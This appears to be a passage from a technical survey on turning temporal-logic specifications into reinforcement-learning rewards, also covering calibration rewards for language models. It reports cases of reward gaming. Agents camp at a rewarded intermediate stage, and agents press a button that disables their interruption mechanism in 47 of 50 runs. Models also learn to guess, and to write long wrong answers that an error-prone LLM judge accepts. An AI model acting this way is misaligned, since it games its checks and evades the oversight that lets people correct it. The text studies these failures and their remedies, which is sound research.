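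"Infinitely often φ" is harder to express as a reward. Let φ mean that the robot is at its charger, and suppose the reward is 1 at every step where φ holds. A robot that passes the charger once every 100 steps satisfies the formula with certainty but averages a reward of 0.01 per step. A robot that either parks at the charger forever or never gets there, with equal probability, satisfies the formula with probability only 0.5 but has an expected average of 0.5.

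Alur and colleagues prove that any reward machine that reads only the labels ranks policies wrongly in some environment. Such a machine must give an average reward at least a fixed margin higher when φ always holds than when it never does. But if φ holds infinitely often and rarely enough, the average reward is arbitrarily close to that of a run where φ never holds.

Le and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, show that a reward without memory can fail even if we know the environment completely. A car drives on a road where it can either stay or turn off to a petrol station, from which it returns to the road. Nothing is left to chance. The car should visit the station exactly once:

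¬p U (p ∧ X always ¬p),

where p holds when the car turns off to the station.

Suppose the reward depends only on the current step, and let c be the reward for staying on the road. A car that visits the station once spends two steps on the detour and all others on the road. Two rewards don't affect an average over infinitely many steps, so its long-run average is c, the same as for a car that never visits. Therefore, for any choice of such rewards, if visiting once is optimal, never visiting is optimal too, although it violates the formula with certainty. If visiting once is not optimal, every optimal policy violates the formula with positive probability.

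A reward machine with three states solves the problem. It records whether the car has visited the station zero times, once, or more than once, and gives a reward of 1 for each step in the "once" state. The average reward is then 1 if the car visits exactly once and 0 otherwise.

### A reward machine for every formula

Le and colleagues prove that every LTL formula has an optimality-preserving translation to a reward machine that uses finite memory and long-run average rewards. The result holds more generally for every ω-regular condition, meaning one that a finite automaton can check on infinite runs.

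Such an automaton accepts or rejects a run based on which automaton states recur infinitely often. As with finite histories, we form the product with the MDP. The construction then relies on end components, which are sets of product states, with some of their actions, in which the agent can stay forever and get from any state to any other. With probability 1, a run eventually settles in an end component and visits all its states infinitely often. An end component is accepting if a run that settles in it this way satisfies the formula.

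Giving a reward of 1 for every step inside an accepting component would also reward some runs that violate the formula. Suppose the agent can stay in state A or step to state B and back, and must visit B infinitely often. The two states together form an accepting component, but an agent that stays in A forever would still collect 1 per step. Le and colleagues therefore fix one action for each state in the component, chosen so that following these actions satisfies the formula. The machine gives a reward of 1 per step while the agent follows them and nothing after a deviation.

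They derive the theorem from two facts:

- Under every policy, the expected long-run average is at most the satisfaction probability.
- For every policy, there is another whose expected average is at least the first one's satisfaction probability. It copies the first policy until it reaches one of the chosen components, then follows the fixed actions.

The highest average therefore equals the highest satisfaction probability, and any policy that achieves this average also achieves that probability. The same inequalities show that a policy within 0.01 of the highest average is also within 0.01 of the highest satisfaction probability.

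The machine described so far must be given the possible transitions in advance. Le and colleagues instead let it record every transition that occurs and work out the components from the record. When the machine records a new transition, it cancels an earlier deviation, because the plan the agent deviated from may have been based on an incomplete record. If the agent repeats an action forever, every possible outcome of that action eventually occurs with probability 1, so the record eventually contains all the transitions the machine needs.

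This memory is finite but huge. A product with ten states and two actions has up to 200 possible transitions, so the machine needs separate states for up to 2²⁰⁰ sets of transitions. If the designer knows which transitions are possible, even without knowing their probabilities, the machine needs only one more state than the automaton.

The result is consistent with the theorem about "infinitely often φ" because that theorem concerns a single machine that reads only labels and has to work in every environment. Here the machine also reads states and actions, and the designer builds a new one for each set of states and actions.

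### Rare transitions and sample sizes

A correct translation does not bound how long learning takes. The usual guarantee of that kind is called probably approximately correct, or PAC. The user chooses an error ε and a failure probability δ. The learner must then, with probability at least 1 − δ, have a policy within ε of the best one after a number of samples that depends only on ε, δ, the formula, and the numbers of states and actions.

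Alur and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee this for "always φ", and show that the proof adapts to "eventually g". Long-run averages can express both, so they have no such guarantee either. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that a PAC guarantee is possible if and only if the formula is finitary, meaning that for some fixed H, the first H steps always decide whether it holds. Of the formulas in the first table, only "φ now and at the next step" is finitary.

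Their basic example has two environments. In both, the agent starts in a state that it leaves with probability p per step, whichever of two actions it takes. In one environment, the first action leads to the goal and the second to a trap; in the other, the actions are swapped. The right action reaches the goal with probability 1, but until the agent has left the start state at least once, it can only guess which action that is. After N samples, it has seen no exit with probability (1 − p)^N. In at least one of the environments, it then guesses wrong with probability at least 1/2. To keep the failure probability at or below δ, it therefore needs

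N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.1, this lower bound is 16 samples if p = 0.1, 161 if p = 0.01 and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. No finite number of samples is enough for every p. For any non-finitary formula, Yang and colleagues construct a pair of environments with the same lower bound.

Small errors in a learned model can also have large effects. Suppose a robot can wait in a safe place or take a lift. In reality, waiting is always safe and the lift always crashes. The robot's model is off by 0.001, so in the model each step of waiting ends in an accident with probability 0.001, and the lift reaches a permanently safe floor with probability 0.001. Waiting forever then leads to an accident with probability 1 in the model, so the best policy for "always safe" is to take the lift, which in reality always crashes. An error of one in a million would have the same result.

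Discounted rewards are robust to such errors, since the distant future hardly counts. Alur and colleagues use this difference to show that "always φ" has no robust reduction to discounted rewards, meaning one that turns nearly optimal policies into nearly optimal policies. The reduction may change the environment, as long as each step in the new environment uses at most one step in the old one. It can't use the transition probabilities, so it would turn two nearly identical environments into two nearly identical ones with the same reward. An optimal policy for one would then be nearly optimal for the other. Translated back to the original environments, that policy would have to both take the lift and wait.

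### Learning in the limit

Learning becomes possible if we drop the requirement of a fixed number of samples. Le and colleagues solve a sequence of discounted problems. In round k, the discount factor is 1 − 1/k, the permitted error is 1/k and the permitted failure probability is 1/k². These failure probabilities have a finite sum, about 1.64, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail. In any given environment, the discounted problems eventually have the right solution, and from some round on, every policy the algorithm returns is optimal.

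This works despite the impossibility theorem because the algorithm never fixes a single discount factor. In the waiting-room example, the slow action becomes optimal once γ exceeds 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4q). The algorithm passes this threshold after round 151 if q = 0.01 and after round 1,501 if q = 0.001. But it can't detect when this happens, and a user who stops it at any point has no guarantee for the current policy.

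In *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) get a similar result for "eventually g" without discounting. PAC learning is possible if we know a positive lower bound on all non-zero transition probabilities. In round k they guess that 1/2^k is such a bound, and they also use 1/2^k as the permitted error and failure probability. The guess is correct once 1/2^k is no larger than the smallest non-zero transition probability. Once 1/2^k is also smaller than the gap between the best and second-best values of memoryless deterministic policies, the learned policy is optimal unless the learning fails in that round.

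For the waiting room with q = 0.001, the gap is 0.4 and the smallest probability is 0.001, so both conditions hold from round 10. The probability that any round from then on returns a wrong policy is at most 1/512. The learner has no access to the gap or the smallest probability, so it still can't determine when to stop. This analysis improves on Le and colleagues' because the critical round depends on properties of the environment, which a designer may be able to estimate.

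Sometimes a designer knows a lower bound. If p is at least 0.01 in the example of Yang and colleagues, 161 samples are enough. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (2026) uses such a bound for policies that can always reach the target. If the target is never more than D steps away, the agent reaches it within D steps with probability at least the bound to the power D. With a bound of 0.1 and D = 3, that is 0.001. Progress towards the target can then be observed in a finite number of samples, but the paper cautions that observing progress doesn't by itself certify that the policy reaches the target with probability 1.

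Another approach is to restrict the formulas. In *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025) study an agent that learns during a single endless run, without resets. In the petrol station example, a second visit would make the machine give a reward of 0 forever, and the agent could learn nothing more about how to succeed. They therefore consider only formulas that no finite history can violate and whose truth doesn't change if we add steps at the start, such as "infinitely often at the charger". If the agent can get from every state of the environment to every other, the product of the environment and their reward machine also has this property. In their experiments, the method learned optimal policies in cases where earlier methods failed because there were no resets.

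Kazemi and colleagues also allow a base reward. Among the policies with the highest satisfaction probability, their algorithm looks for the one with the highest average base reward. Unlike truncation, this method never accepts a lower satisfaction probability in exchange for a higher reward.

### Discounting the formula itself

The last option is to change what the formula means. In *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, Alur, Bastani and colleagues study a logic in which each temporal operator has a discount factor λ below 1 and a run gets a value between 0 and 1. If p is first true at position n, counting from 0, "eventually p" has the value λⁿ. If p is first false at position n, "always p" has the value 1 − λⁿ, and it has the value 1 only if p is never false. The value of "not p" is still 1 minus the value of p, and the value of "p and q" is the smaller of their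 two values.

Discounting makes PAC learning possible because every formula becomes nearly finitary. With λ = 0.99, whatever happens after the first 459 steps changes the value by at most 0.01. If all operators share one λ, each formula also has a reward machine whose discounted sum equals the formula's value on every run. For "eventually p", the machine gives a reward of 1 − λ at every step from the first p onwards, which adds up to λⁿ if p first holds at step n. To negate a formula, we replace each reward c with (1 − λ) − c.

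However, the value no longer measures the satisfaction probability. For "eventually g", its expected value is the discounted first-visit reward, so the agent with the waiting room still takes the risky action if λ = 0.99 and q = 0.01. That is now the correct solution, because the formula's value depends on how soon the agent reaches g as well as whether it does.

The meaning of "always" changes even more. With λ = 0.99, a policy that is certain to cause an accident at step 1,000 has the value 0.99996 for "always safe". A policy that causes an accident immediately with probability 0.001, and otherwise never causes one, has the value 0.999. The logic therefore ranks a certain accident above a 99.9% chance of permanent safety.

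Contradictions can also have a positive value. The formula "always p and eventually not p" is false on every run in ordinary LTL. If p becomes false after n steps, the formula's discounted value is the smaller of 1 − λⁿ and λⁿ, which is close to 1/2 when n is 69. An agent that controls p will therefore keep it true for 69 steps and then make it false.

With several discount factors, the best policy may need unlimited memory. In one example, the agent waits a random time before it can start a stretch of p₁. It must later end that stretch to reach p₂. The longer it has waited, the longer the stretch should be, and no finite memory can distinguish all possible waiting times. Finite-memory policies can still come as close to the optimum as we like.

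## The limits of two-valued rewards

An indicator reward can be hard to learn from even when it expresses the task exactly, because an agent that never satisfies the formula never receives any reward. A reward that is easy to learn from can also omit something the designer cares about. Critics of two-valued rewards raise both problems.

### Waiting for the first reward

Suppose success requires ten independent steps, and an untrained agent gets each step right with probability 0.5. It will need about 2¹⁰ = 1,024 episodes to earn its first reward. With a probability of 0.6 per step, it would need only about 165. But the reward doesn't help the agent get from 0.5 to 0.6, because an episode with nine correct steps earns 0, just like an episode with none. Many algorithms compare the rewards of a group of runs and make the behaviour in the better runs more likely, so they can't learn from a group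 in which every run earns 0.

*Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) shows that this can happen even in small environments. In one, an agent on a 9×9 grid must visit several colours in order without hitting a wall. With a reward of 1 for satisfying the formula and 0 otherwise, none of 28 training runs found a satisfying policy, even with up to two million episodes of training. With potential-based shaping towards satisfaction, all 28 did. On a larger grid with a moving enemy, none of 11 runs succeeded with the 0/1 reward, and all 11 did with shaping. Bacchiani proves that the shaped reward has the same optimal policies as the 0/1 reward, so the 0/1 reward specified the right task and the learner failed only because it lacked guidance.

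### Degrees of satisfaction

Quantitative semantics replaces true and false with a number that measures how well a formula holds. On a scale from 0 to 1, "not" turns v into 1 − v, "and" takes the minimum of two values, and "or" takes the maximum. "Always φ" is the minimum of φ's values over all steps, and "eventually φ" is the maximum. If every atom is 0 or 1, these rules give the ordinary indicator.

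Signal temporal logic (STL) uses a signed scale. Its formulas describe measurements that change over time, and its operators can have deadlines, such as "within 30 steps". *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) defines the robustness of x > b as x − b. It again uses the minimum for "and" and the maximum for "or", and negation flips the sign. A formula holds if its robustness is positive and fails if it is negative, and the absolute value is the margin. For x ≥ 4 on the die, the outcomes 3 and 1 have robustness −1 and −3.

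For example, suppose a robot must go beyond x = 3, later go below x = −3, and always stay between −6 and 6. If it turns around at 4 and −4, it passes each target's edge by 1 and stays 2 away from the limits at 6 and −6, so its robustness is the smaller margin, 1. The best turning points are 4.5 and −4.5, halfway between each target's edge and the nearest limit, which give a robustness of 1.5.

An agent with this score as its reward can learn from a near miss. But the minimum hides progress on every requirement except the worst one. If three requirements have robustness −5, −4 and −1, satisfying the last two still leaves the score at −5. For "always φ", one bad moment caps the score for the rest of the run.

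The minimum also compares quantities with different units. Suppose a warehouse robot must stop less than 1 metre from an object that weighs less than 10 kilograms. If it stops 3 metres from an 11-kilogram object, the margins are −2 and −1, so the distance determines the score. If we measure the distance in kilometres, its margin becomes −0.002, and the weight determines the score. The choice of units doesn't change whether the formula holds, but it changes which requirement the agent is rewarded for improving. Designers can rescale all the atoms, which amounts to choosing how much each one counts.

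Finally, an agent can raise its score without satisfying the formula. A robot that moves from 5 metres to 0.1 metres from its target gains 4.9 points but still fails. Where outcomes are random, maximising expected robustness can make violations more frequent. Suppose policy A always satisfies the formula with robustness 0.1, while policy B has robustness 1.5 with probability 0.4 and −0.5 with probability 0.6. B has the higher expected robustness, 0.3 compared with 0.1, but violates the formula in 60% of runs.

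For this reason, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, do not maximise expected robustness and use it only for evaluation. There they set negative robustness values to 0, which truncates the robustness to the formula. In the example, this widens the gap between A and B, with A at 0.1 and B at 0.6. Readers therefore also need the satisfaction rate, which they report alongside the robustness.

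### Graded monitors

*Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2026) turns formulas with values between 0 and 1 into rewards at every step. Its monitor is a finite machine with registers that store the current values of the formula's parts, including running minima and maxima. At each step, the monitor updates the registers and gives the agent a reward equal to the value of the whole formula multiplied by a weight the designer chooses. If the agent violates a safety formula, the reward is 0 or a fixed penalty for the rest of the run.

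The monitor's size grows only linearly with the formula, while an ordinary automaton can grow doubly exponentially. But the reward depends on the real numbers in the registers, so the state has to include them. The product that Adalat and Belardinelli define, however, adds only the machine's finite state.

They trained agents in 12 standard environments with three kinds of reward: the environment's hand-written one, a 0/1 monitor and a graded monitor. To compare them, they used a separate measure of task completion, hidden from the agent and averaged over the episodes of training. Here are half of the results:

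| Environment | Hand-written | 0/1 monitor | Graded monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 99.1% | 4.8% | 94.8% |
| Pendulum | 74.4% | 45.0% | 72.1% |
| Mountain Car | 39.8% | 37.0% | 42.3% |
| Lunar Lander | 57.5% | 43.4% | 45.6% |
| Taxi | 71.2% | 46.5% | 52.8% |
| Frozen Lake | 58.9% | 62.2% | 59.0% |

The graded monitor beat the 0/1 monitor in 11 of the 12 environments, and by a wide margin in Acrobot, where the agent must swing up a jointed arm. The exception was Frozen Lake, a small grid with holes. Adalat and Belardinelli remark that distances in such grids ignore obstacles, so a graded reward can lead the agent towards places where it gets stuck.

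The hand-written reward beat the graded monitor in nine environments. Some hand-written rewards use information that the agent can't observe. Adalat and Belardinelli did not allow such information in their formulas.

The measure of task completion also favours graded rewards, because it gives partial credit for near misses. In the cart-pole environment, where a cart has to balance a pole and move to a target, the measure is the average of how upright the pole is and how far the cart has come. The graded monitor uses the same two numbers as its atoms. Comparing how often the agents satisfied the 0/1 formula might have given a different result.

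### Deadlines and stages

Robustness depends on the whole history, so an agent that receives it as a reward needs some memory. Bozkurt and colleagues instead build a reward machine from the STL formula. Whenever the agent takes on an obligation with a deadline, such as returning to the centre within 30 steps, the machine can start a new clock for it. The machine splits a total weight of 1 among the obligations it is tracking, and the reward at each step is proportional to the combined weight of those currently met. One open obligation therefore lowers the reward, but the others still count towards it, whereas a minimum would reflect only the lowest-scoring obligation.

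The machine can also give each atom a probability of being true. If the target region runs from 3 to 5, for example, a robot at 3.1 counts as inside with probability 0.6, as if its position were slightly uncertain, and a robot at 3.5 counts as inside with certainty. A second version of the machine uses the plain indicator for each atom.

Bozkurt and colleagues tested both versions on five simulated systems, from the cart-pole to a robotic hand. They used the task with targets beyond 3 and −3 and unsafe zones beyond 6 and −6. In the harder variant, the agent also had to return to the region between −2 and 2 within 30 steps of visiting a target. The competing agents received robustness as their reward at every step. Some observed the last 5, 50 or 500 positions, and others had a recurrent network as memory.

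Without the deadline, both machines quickly led to policies that always satisfied the formula, and they did better than the competitors in all but one system, where the results were similar. Adding the deadline made the competitors much worse, but the machines still led to optimal or nearly optimal satisfaction rates.

The softened and two-valued atoms gave almost the same satisfaction rates. Softening mainly increased the margin by which the agents satisfied the formula. The better satisfaction rates in these tasks therefore came mostly from tracking the obligations and rewarding the agents for each one.

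Gómez Ruiz and colleagues also combine reward machines with STL, but they use STL formulas to detect the events that move the machine from one stage to the next. In their first experiment, an agent on a grid must pick up a key and then open a door. The original reward is 0 for failure and between 0.1 and 1 for success, depending on speed, so it is a speed bonus truncated to success. The reward machine adds the stage "has the key", attaches a reward to each change of stage and lets the agent observe the current stage.

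Five agents of each kind trained on each grid size. On the largest grid, 12×12, the agents with the machine scored 0.98 on average and those without it 0.20. The second group's average and standard deviation are consistent with one successful run scoring 0.98 and four complete failures. On the 11×11 grid they are consistent with two successes, and on the 8×8 grid with four. Success with a scarce reward thus depended on luck, since an agent that happened to find the door during training learned the task about as well as the agents with the machine. Because the machine changed both the reward and what the agent observed, the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

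When intermediate stages are rewarded, an agent can again earn reward without completing the task. In the cart-pole experiment by Gómez Ruiz and colleagues, the cart had to visit region A and then stay in region B. The agent earned 1 per step at first, 2 per step after reaching A, and 10 per step in B. Some agents stayed near A and collected about 800 points per episode, while an agent that completed the task got about 3,000.

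Gómez Ruiz and colleagues fixed this with another formula, which holds if the cart begins a stretch of 300 steps on the left side at some time between steps 100 and 200. When they ended the run once this formula held, the agents completed the task in all ten training runs. They could write the formula only because they had already seen how the agents got stuck.

### Relabelling failed attempts

Hindsight experience replay, introduced in 2017, lets an agent learn from a failed run by treating it as a successful attempt to reach the state it actually reached. After a failure, the learner stores a copy of the run in which that state replaces the intended goal, and recomputes the reward, so the copy contains a reward of 1. A neural network that takes the goal as an input can then generalise from the goals the agent has reached to the intended one.

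Applying this to a temporal formula requires a goal that the learner can compare with a state. Olivieri and colleagues use product states, which pair an environment state with an automaton state. The true goal is a product state from which the next move completes the formula, and the substitute goal is the last product state of the failed run. The learner also copies each run and replaces the automaton state in the copies, as QRM does for reward machines. If the automaton has four states, each real run yields eight artificial ones.

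Adalat and Belardinelli trained a simulated car on four parking tasks, with 20 runs per task and method. Replacing automaton states helped when the formula had many stages, but not when the car rarely reached the goal. The combined method was best or close to best on every task. They caution that choosing substitute goals becomes intractable in large or partly hidden state spaces, and that relabelling may bias the learner's estimates of future reward. The experiments don't test these limits.

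### Predicting satisfaction

In *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives*, Brozovich, Zhang and Ying (2026) train a predictor network instead of building an automaton. The predictor estimates from a partial run whether the agent will satisfy the formula later in that run, and its training labels come from completed runs. The policy receives the predictor's internal features and the current state, but its reward still arrives only at the end of the run.

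This works if the features contain the same information as the automaton state. Brozovich and colleagues prove that they do if the predictor accurately estimates the probability of success under the current policy and this probability differs enough between any two automaton states. In their experiments with a four-legged robot, a linear classifier recovered the automaton state from the predictor's memory with over 99% accuracy. But the second condition fails when reward is scarcest, because a policy that never succeeds has a success probability of 0 from every automaton state.

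The robot had to visit two landmarks repeatedly, go to a fourth landmark whenever it visited a third, and avoid a forbidden zone and a second robot. Over five training runs, the average reward was 0.091 with the predictor, compared with 0.072 and 0.057 for two methods that were given the automaton. The predictor method was the slowest of the three to converge.

Another task requires the agent to do one errand n times and then another n times, for any n. No finite automaton can check this for every n, because it can count only up to a fixed limit. The reward was n. With the predictor, four of five runs reached n = 9 and the other stayed at n = 1. A competing method with an automaton that could count to 15 reached n = 2, and standard methods reached about n = 1.

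This result is only partly due to the predictor. Brozovich and colleagues also replaced each run's reward R with exp(βR) before comparing runs, to give more weight to rare high rewards. The average was 7.4 with β = 10 but only 1.0 with β = 1, no better than the standard methods, which didn't use this weighting.

The weighting also has no effect when the reward is always 0 or 1. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each transformed reward and divides by the standard deviation. With such a reward, exp(βR) = 1 + (e^β − 1)·R, and this normalisation cancels both constants, so the result is the same for every positive β. The weighting can emphasise the best runs only if the reward scores them higher than other good runs.

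### Severity and vacuous satisfaction

A two-valued reward also can't distinguish minor violations from serious ones, and this would remain true even if learning were instant. Suppose the formula is "the car never leaves its lane". A car that briefly crosses the line and a car that drives into oncoming traffic both earn 0. If every available policy sometimes violates the formula, the indicator gives no reason to prefer the harmless violations. Truncating another reward to the formula doesn't help, because every violation still earns 0. A designer can add up the indicators of several increasingly strict formulas, but then has to decide how much weight to give each one.

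A formula can also hold for the wrong reason. "Every request is answered" holds if no request ever comes, which logicians call vacuous satisfaction. For a single state, the indicator of "if φ then ψ" is 1 − [φ]·(1 − [ψ]), which is 1 wherever φ fails. An agent that can prevent requests can therefore earn the full reward without ever answering one. Using degrees of satisfaction instead of two values doesn't change this, since max(1 − φ, ψ) is also 1 when φ is 0.

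Bacchiani measured how often this happens in a version of Frozen Lake. The agent has to reach a goal, avoid the holes and, if it ever steps on a square called "act", later step on one called "reset":

eventually goal ∧ always ¬hole ∧ always (act → eventually reset).

One path to the goal passes through "act" and then "reset", while another avoids "act". Both take eight moves and satisfy the formula. To distinguish them, Bacchiani replaces "reset" with "false", which turns the last clause into "always ¬act". A run that still satisfies the changed formula is vacuous with respect to "reset", because the reset played no part in satisfying the original. A policy's vacuity score is the share of its successful runs that are vacuous.

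He trained 50 agents with each of three rewards. He then compared each agent's vacuity score with the average score of the other agents that had about the same satisfaction probability and task reward. The table gives the mean difference and its 95% confidence interval.

| Training reward | Difference in vacuity score |
|---|---|
| 1 for satisfying the formula, 0 otherwise | +0.24 (0.15 to 0.33) |
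| The same with potential-based shaping | −0.17 (−0.27 to −0.06) |
| Original task reward, without the formula | −0.07 (−0.19 to 0.03) |

The 0/1 reward and the shaped reward have the same optimal policies, and both paths are optimal, so the difference depends on which optimal policy the learner happens to find. This result comes from a single small environment, so it doesn't show that 0/1 rewards generally lead to more vacuous behaviour. In a taxi environment, for example, all agents avoided the situation that would have triggered the obligation, whichever reward they received.

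Vacuous satisfaction isn't always bad. A robot that never starts a fire can vacuously satisfy the clause "if a fire starts, put it out", and we want robots that don't start fires. But if no fire ever starts, the robot's record contains no evidence about what it would do if one did. Bacchiani recommends adding tests that force the triggering condition and, if two policies are otherwise equal, preferring the one that has exercised the clause.

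Bacchiani proves that it can be misleading to test whether a clause influenced training by weakening it, training again and comparing the policies. If some policy satisfies the original formula with probability 1, it also satisfies any weaker formula with probability 1, so it is optimal for both 0/1 rewards. The two trained policies may then differ only because the learner chose a different optimal policy the second time.

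The problem does not arise when two rewards have no shared optimum. When one formula required the agent to visit "act" and another forbade it, all 50 agents in each group learned to satisfy their group's formula. A designer who wants the agent to exercise a clause can therefore make the formula require the event that triggers it, if that event is safe to cause.

### Guessing and calibration

For language models, the usual formula is "the answer is correct". If an answer is right with probability p, giving it has an expected reward of p, while "I don't know" earns 0. Guessing is therefore better whenever p is positive. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) likewise derives that never abstaining is the optimal strategy on tests graded this way. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviews the evaluations on popular leaderboards and finds that only WildBench gives any credit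 for expressing uncertainty, and that credit is minimal.

One remedy is to give "I don't know" a reward *a* between 0 and 1. The model then maximizes its expected reward by answering only if its probability *p* of being correct is greater than *a*. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate values of *a* can substantially reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. The designer has to choose *a* carefully, because a model whose accuracy is still below *a* early in training maximizes its reward by always abstaining, and then it gets no reward for finding correct answers.

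Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, ask the model for a confidence q between 0 and 1 along with its answer. With c = 1 for a correct answer and c = 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

c − (q − c)².

The squared term is the Brier score, which weather forecasters have long used to evaluate probabilities. A correct answer with full confidence earns 1, a wrong answer with full confidence earns −1, and a wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0.

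If the answer is right with probability p, the expected Brier score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Subtracting it from p gives an expected reward of

p² − (q − p)².

For any given answer, the expected reward is highest at q = p, where it equals p². Since p² increases with p, the model should also give the answer that is most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove both properties, so rewarding honest confidence does not reduce accuracy, at least for an optimal policy.

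If the Brier score has a weight above 1, the model can earn more from an answer that is certain to be wrong than from one that might be right. A weight of 1 or less never creates this incentive. With a weight of 2, for example, the best expected reward for an answer with probability p of being right is 2p² − p, which is negative for every p between 0 and 1/2. A surely wrong answer given with zero confidence earns 0, so the model would do better to give it than an answer with a 40% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues point out that the logarithmic score, another standard measure for probabilities, creates the same incentive. Even with a weight of 1, the logarithmic score makes a surely wrong answer better than any answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right.

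They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of these paragraphs for a third of the questions, both for another third and neither for the rest, so the model often had to answer with incomplete evidence. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between confidence and accuracy when the answers are sorted into ten groups by confidence. The last two columns are averages over six sets of questions that the model wasn't trained on.

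| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy elsewhere | Calibration error elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right or wrong | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| With Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

After training with the right-or-wrong reward, the calibration error on HotpotQA was exactly the share of wrong answers, 37%. On the other questions, it also matched the share of wrong answers, 46%. A model that was fully confident in every answer would have the same calibration errors. Adding the Brier score almost eliminated the error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. It only halved the error on the other questions, so the model's confidence was far from reliable on unfamiliar tasks.

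A separate classifier, trained to predict whether the first model's answers were right, reduced the calibration error to 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on other datasets. This was close to the result of training with the Brier score, but the classifier requires training and running a second large model. Damani and colleagues also trained models on maths problems, where using the Brier score reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10.

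Later work changes where the confidence comes from or what the reward compares it with. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the combination of correctness and Brier score but also uses the confidence the model expresses while reasoning. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) replaces the Brier score with a reward based on entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. Its comparison model was trained on the Brier score alone. Without a separate reward for correctness, a model can earn the maximum reward by giving answers that are certain to be wrong and reporting zero confidence in them.

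### The case for two values

Defenders of two-valued rewards reply that their simplicity outweighs these drawbacks. The expected reward is a probability, so it is hard to misread. Anyone who has the formula and a record of the run can check whether the agent earned its reward. A single formula also needs no weights, while nearly every remedy above introduces some, whether for scaling the atoms, rewarding stages or rewarding abstention.

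They can also point to cases where the hand-written reward was the problem. In one of Bacchiani's environments, the agent can press a button that disables its interruption mechanism, and the original reward makes pressing it worthwhile. Agents trained on that reward pressed it in 47 of 50 runs. With a 0/1 reward for "eventually goal and always not button", none of the 50 agents pressed it, and all reached the highest possible probability of satisfying the formula. In another environment, the agent has to fetch gold without drinking whisky, because drinking it makes the agent's later movements unreliable. The original reward has a safe optimum here, but only 27 of 50 agents found it with the standard amount of training, compared with all 50 for the 0/1 reward.

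For language models, the right-or-wrong reward raised accuracy on HotpotQA by 23 percentage points. Damani and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference exactly, so some of this gain may come from the model learning to present answers in the expected form. Xin and colleagues got large gains in maths by rewarding only format and length. A rise in accuracy therefore does not by itself show that the model learned from the correctness of its answers.

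Damani and colleagues' method also shows that a designer can keep the two-valued check and still get a graded reward. The Brier score depends only on whether the answer is right and on the model's own confidence, and the confidence is what makes the reward graded. The check remains as easy to repeat as before.

#### When the checker errs

All of this assumes that the check is correct. If it isn't, the agent receives the indicator of "the checker accepts the answer" instead of "the answer is correct". Suppose the checker rejects a correct answer with probability m and accepts a wrong one with probability f. An answer that is right with probability p then has an expected reward of

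p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f = f + (1 − m − f)·p.

If m and f are the same for all answers and add up to less than 1, the expected reward still increases with p, so the best policy stays the same. The errors do slow learning, because they shrink the differences in expected reward between policies. With m = 0.1 and f = 0.05, for example, these differences shrink by 15%.

The errors do more damage if they depend on the kind of answer. Many evaluations use language models as judges, for example to decide whether 1.5 and 3/2 are the same answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* cites evidence that such judges make mistakes even in mathematics and sometimes accept long answers that are wrong. Suppose a short answer is right with probability 0.6 and the judge always grades it correctly. A long answer is right with probability 0.4, but the judge accepts all of the right ones and half of the wrong ones.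 The expected reward is 0.6 for a short answer and 0.4 + 0.6 · 0.5 = 0.7 for a long one, so the model learns to write long answers even though they are wrong more often.

The Brier score doesn't correct this, because the same judge provides c. The model scores best by giving the long answer a confidence of 0.7, the probability that the judge accepts it, although the answer is right with probability only 0.4. The model would look perfectly calibrated in any test that used the same judge.

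Checker errors also matter more when success is rare. If a model solves one problem in 1,000 and the checker accepts 1% of wrong solutions, about ten of every eleven rewards go to wrong solutions. Because so few solutions are rewarded, a second, more careful checker could find nearly all the undeserved rewards by examining only about eleven of every 1,000 solutions, provided it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first.
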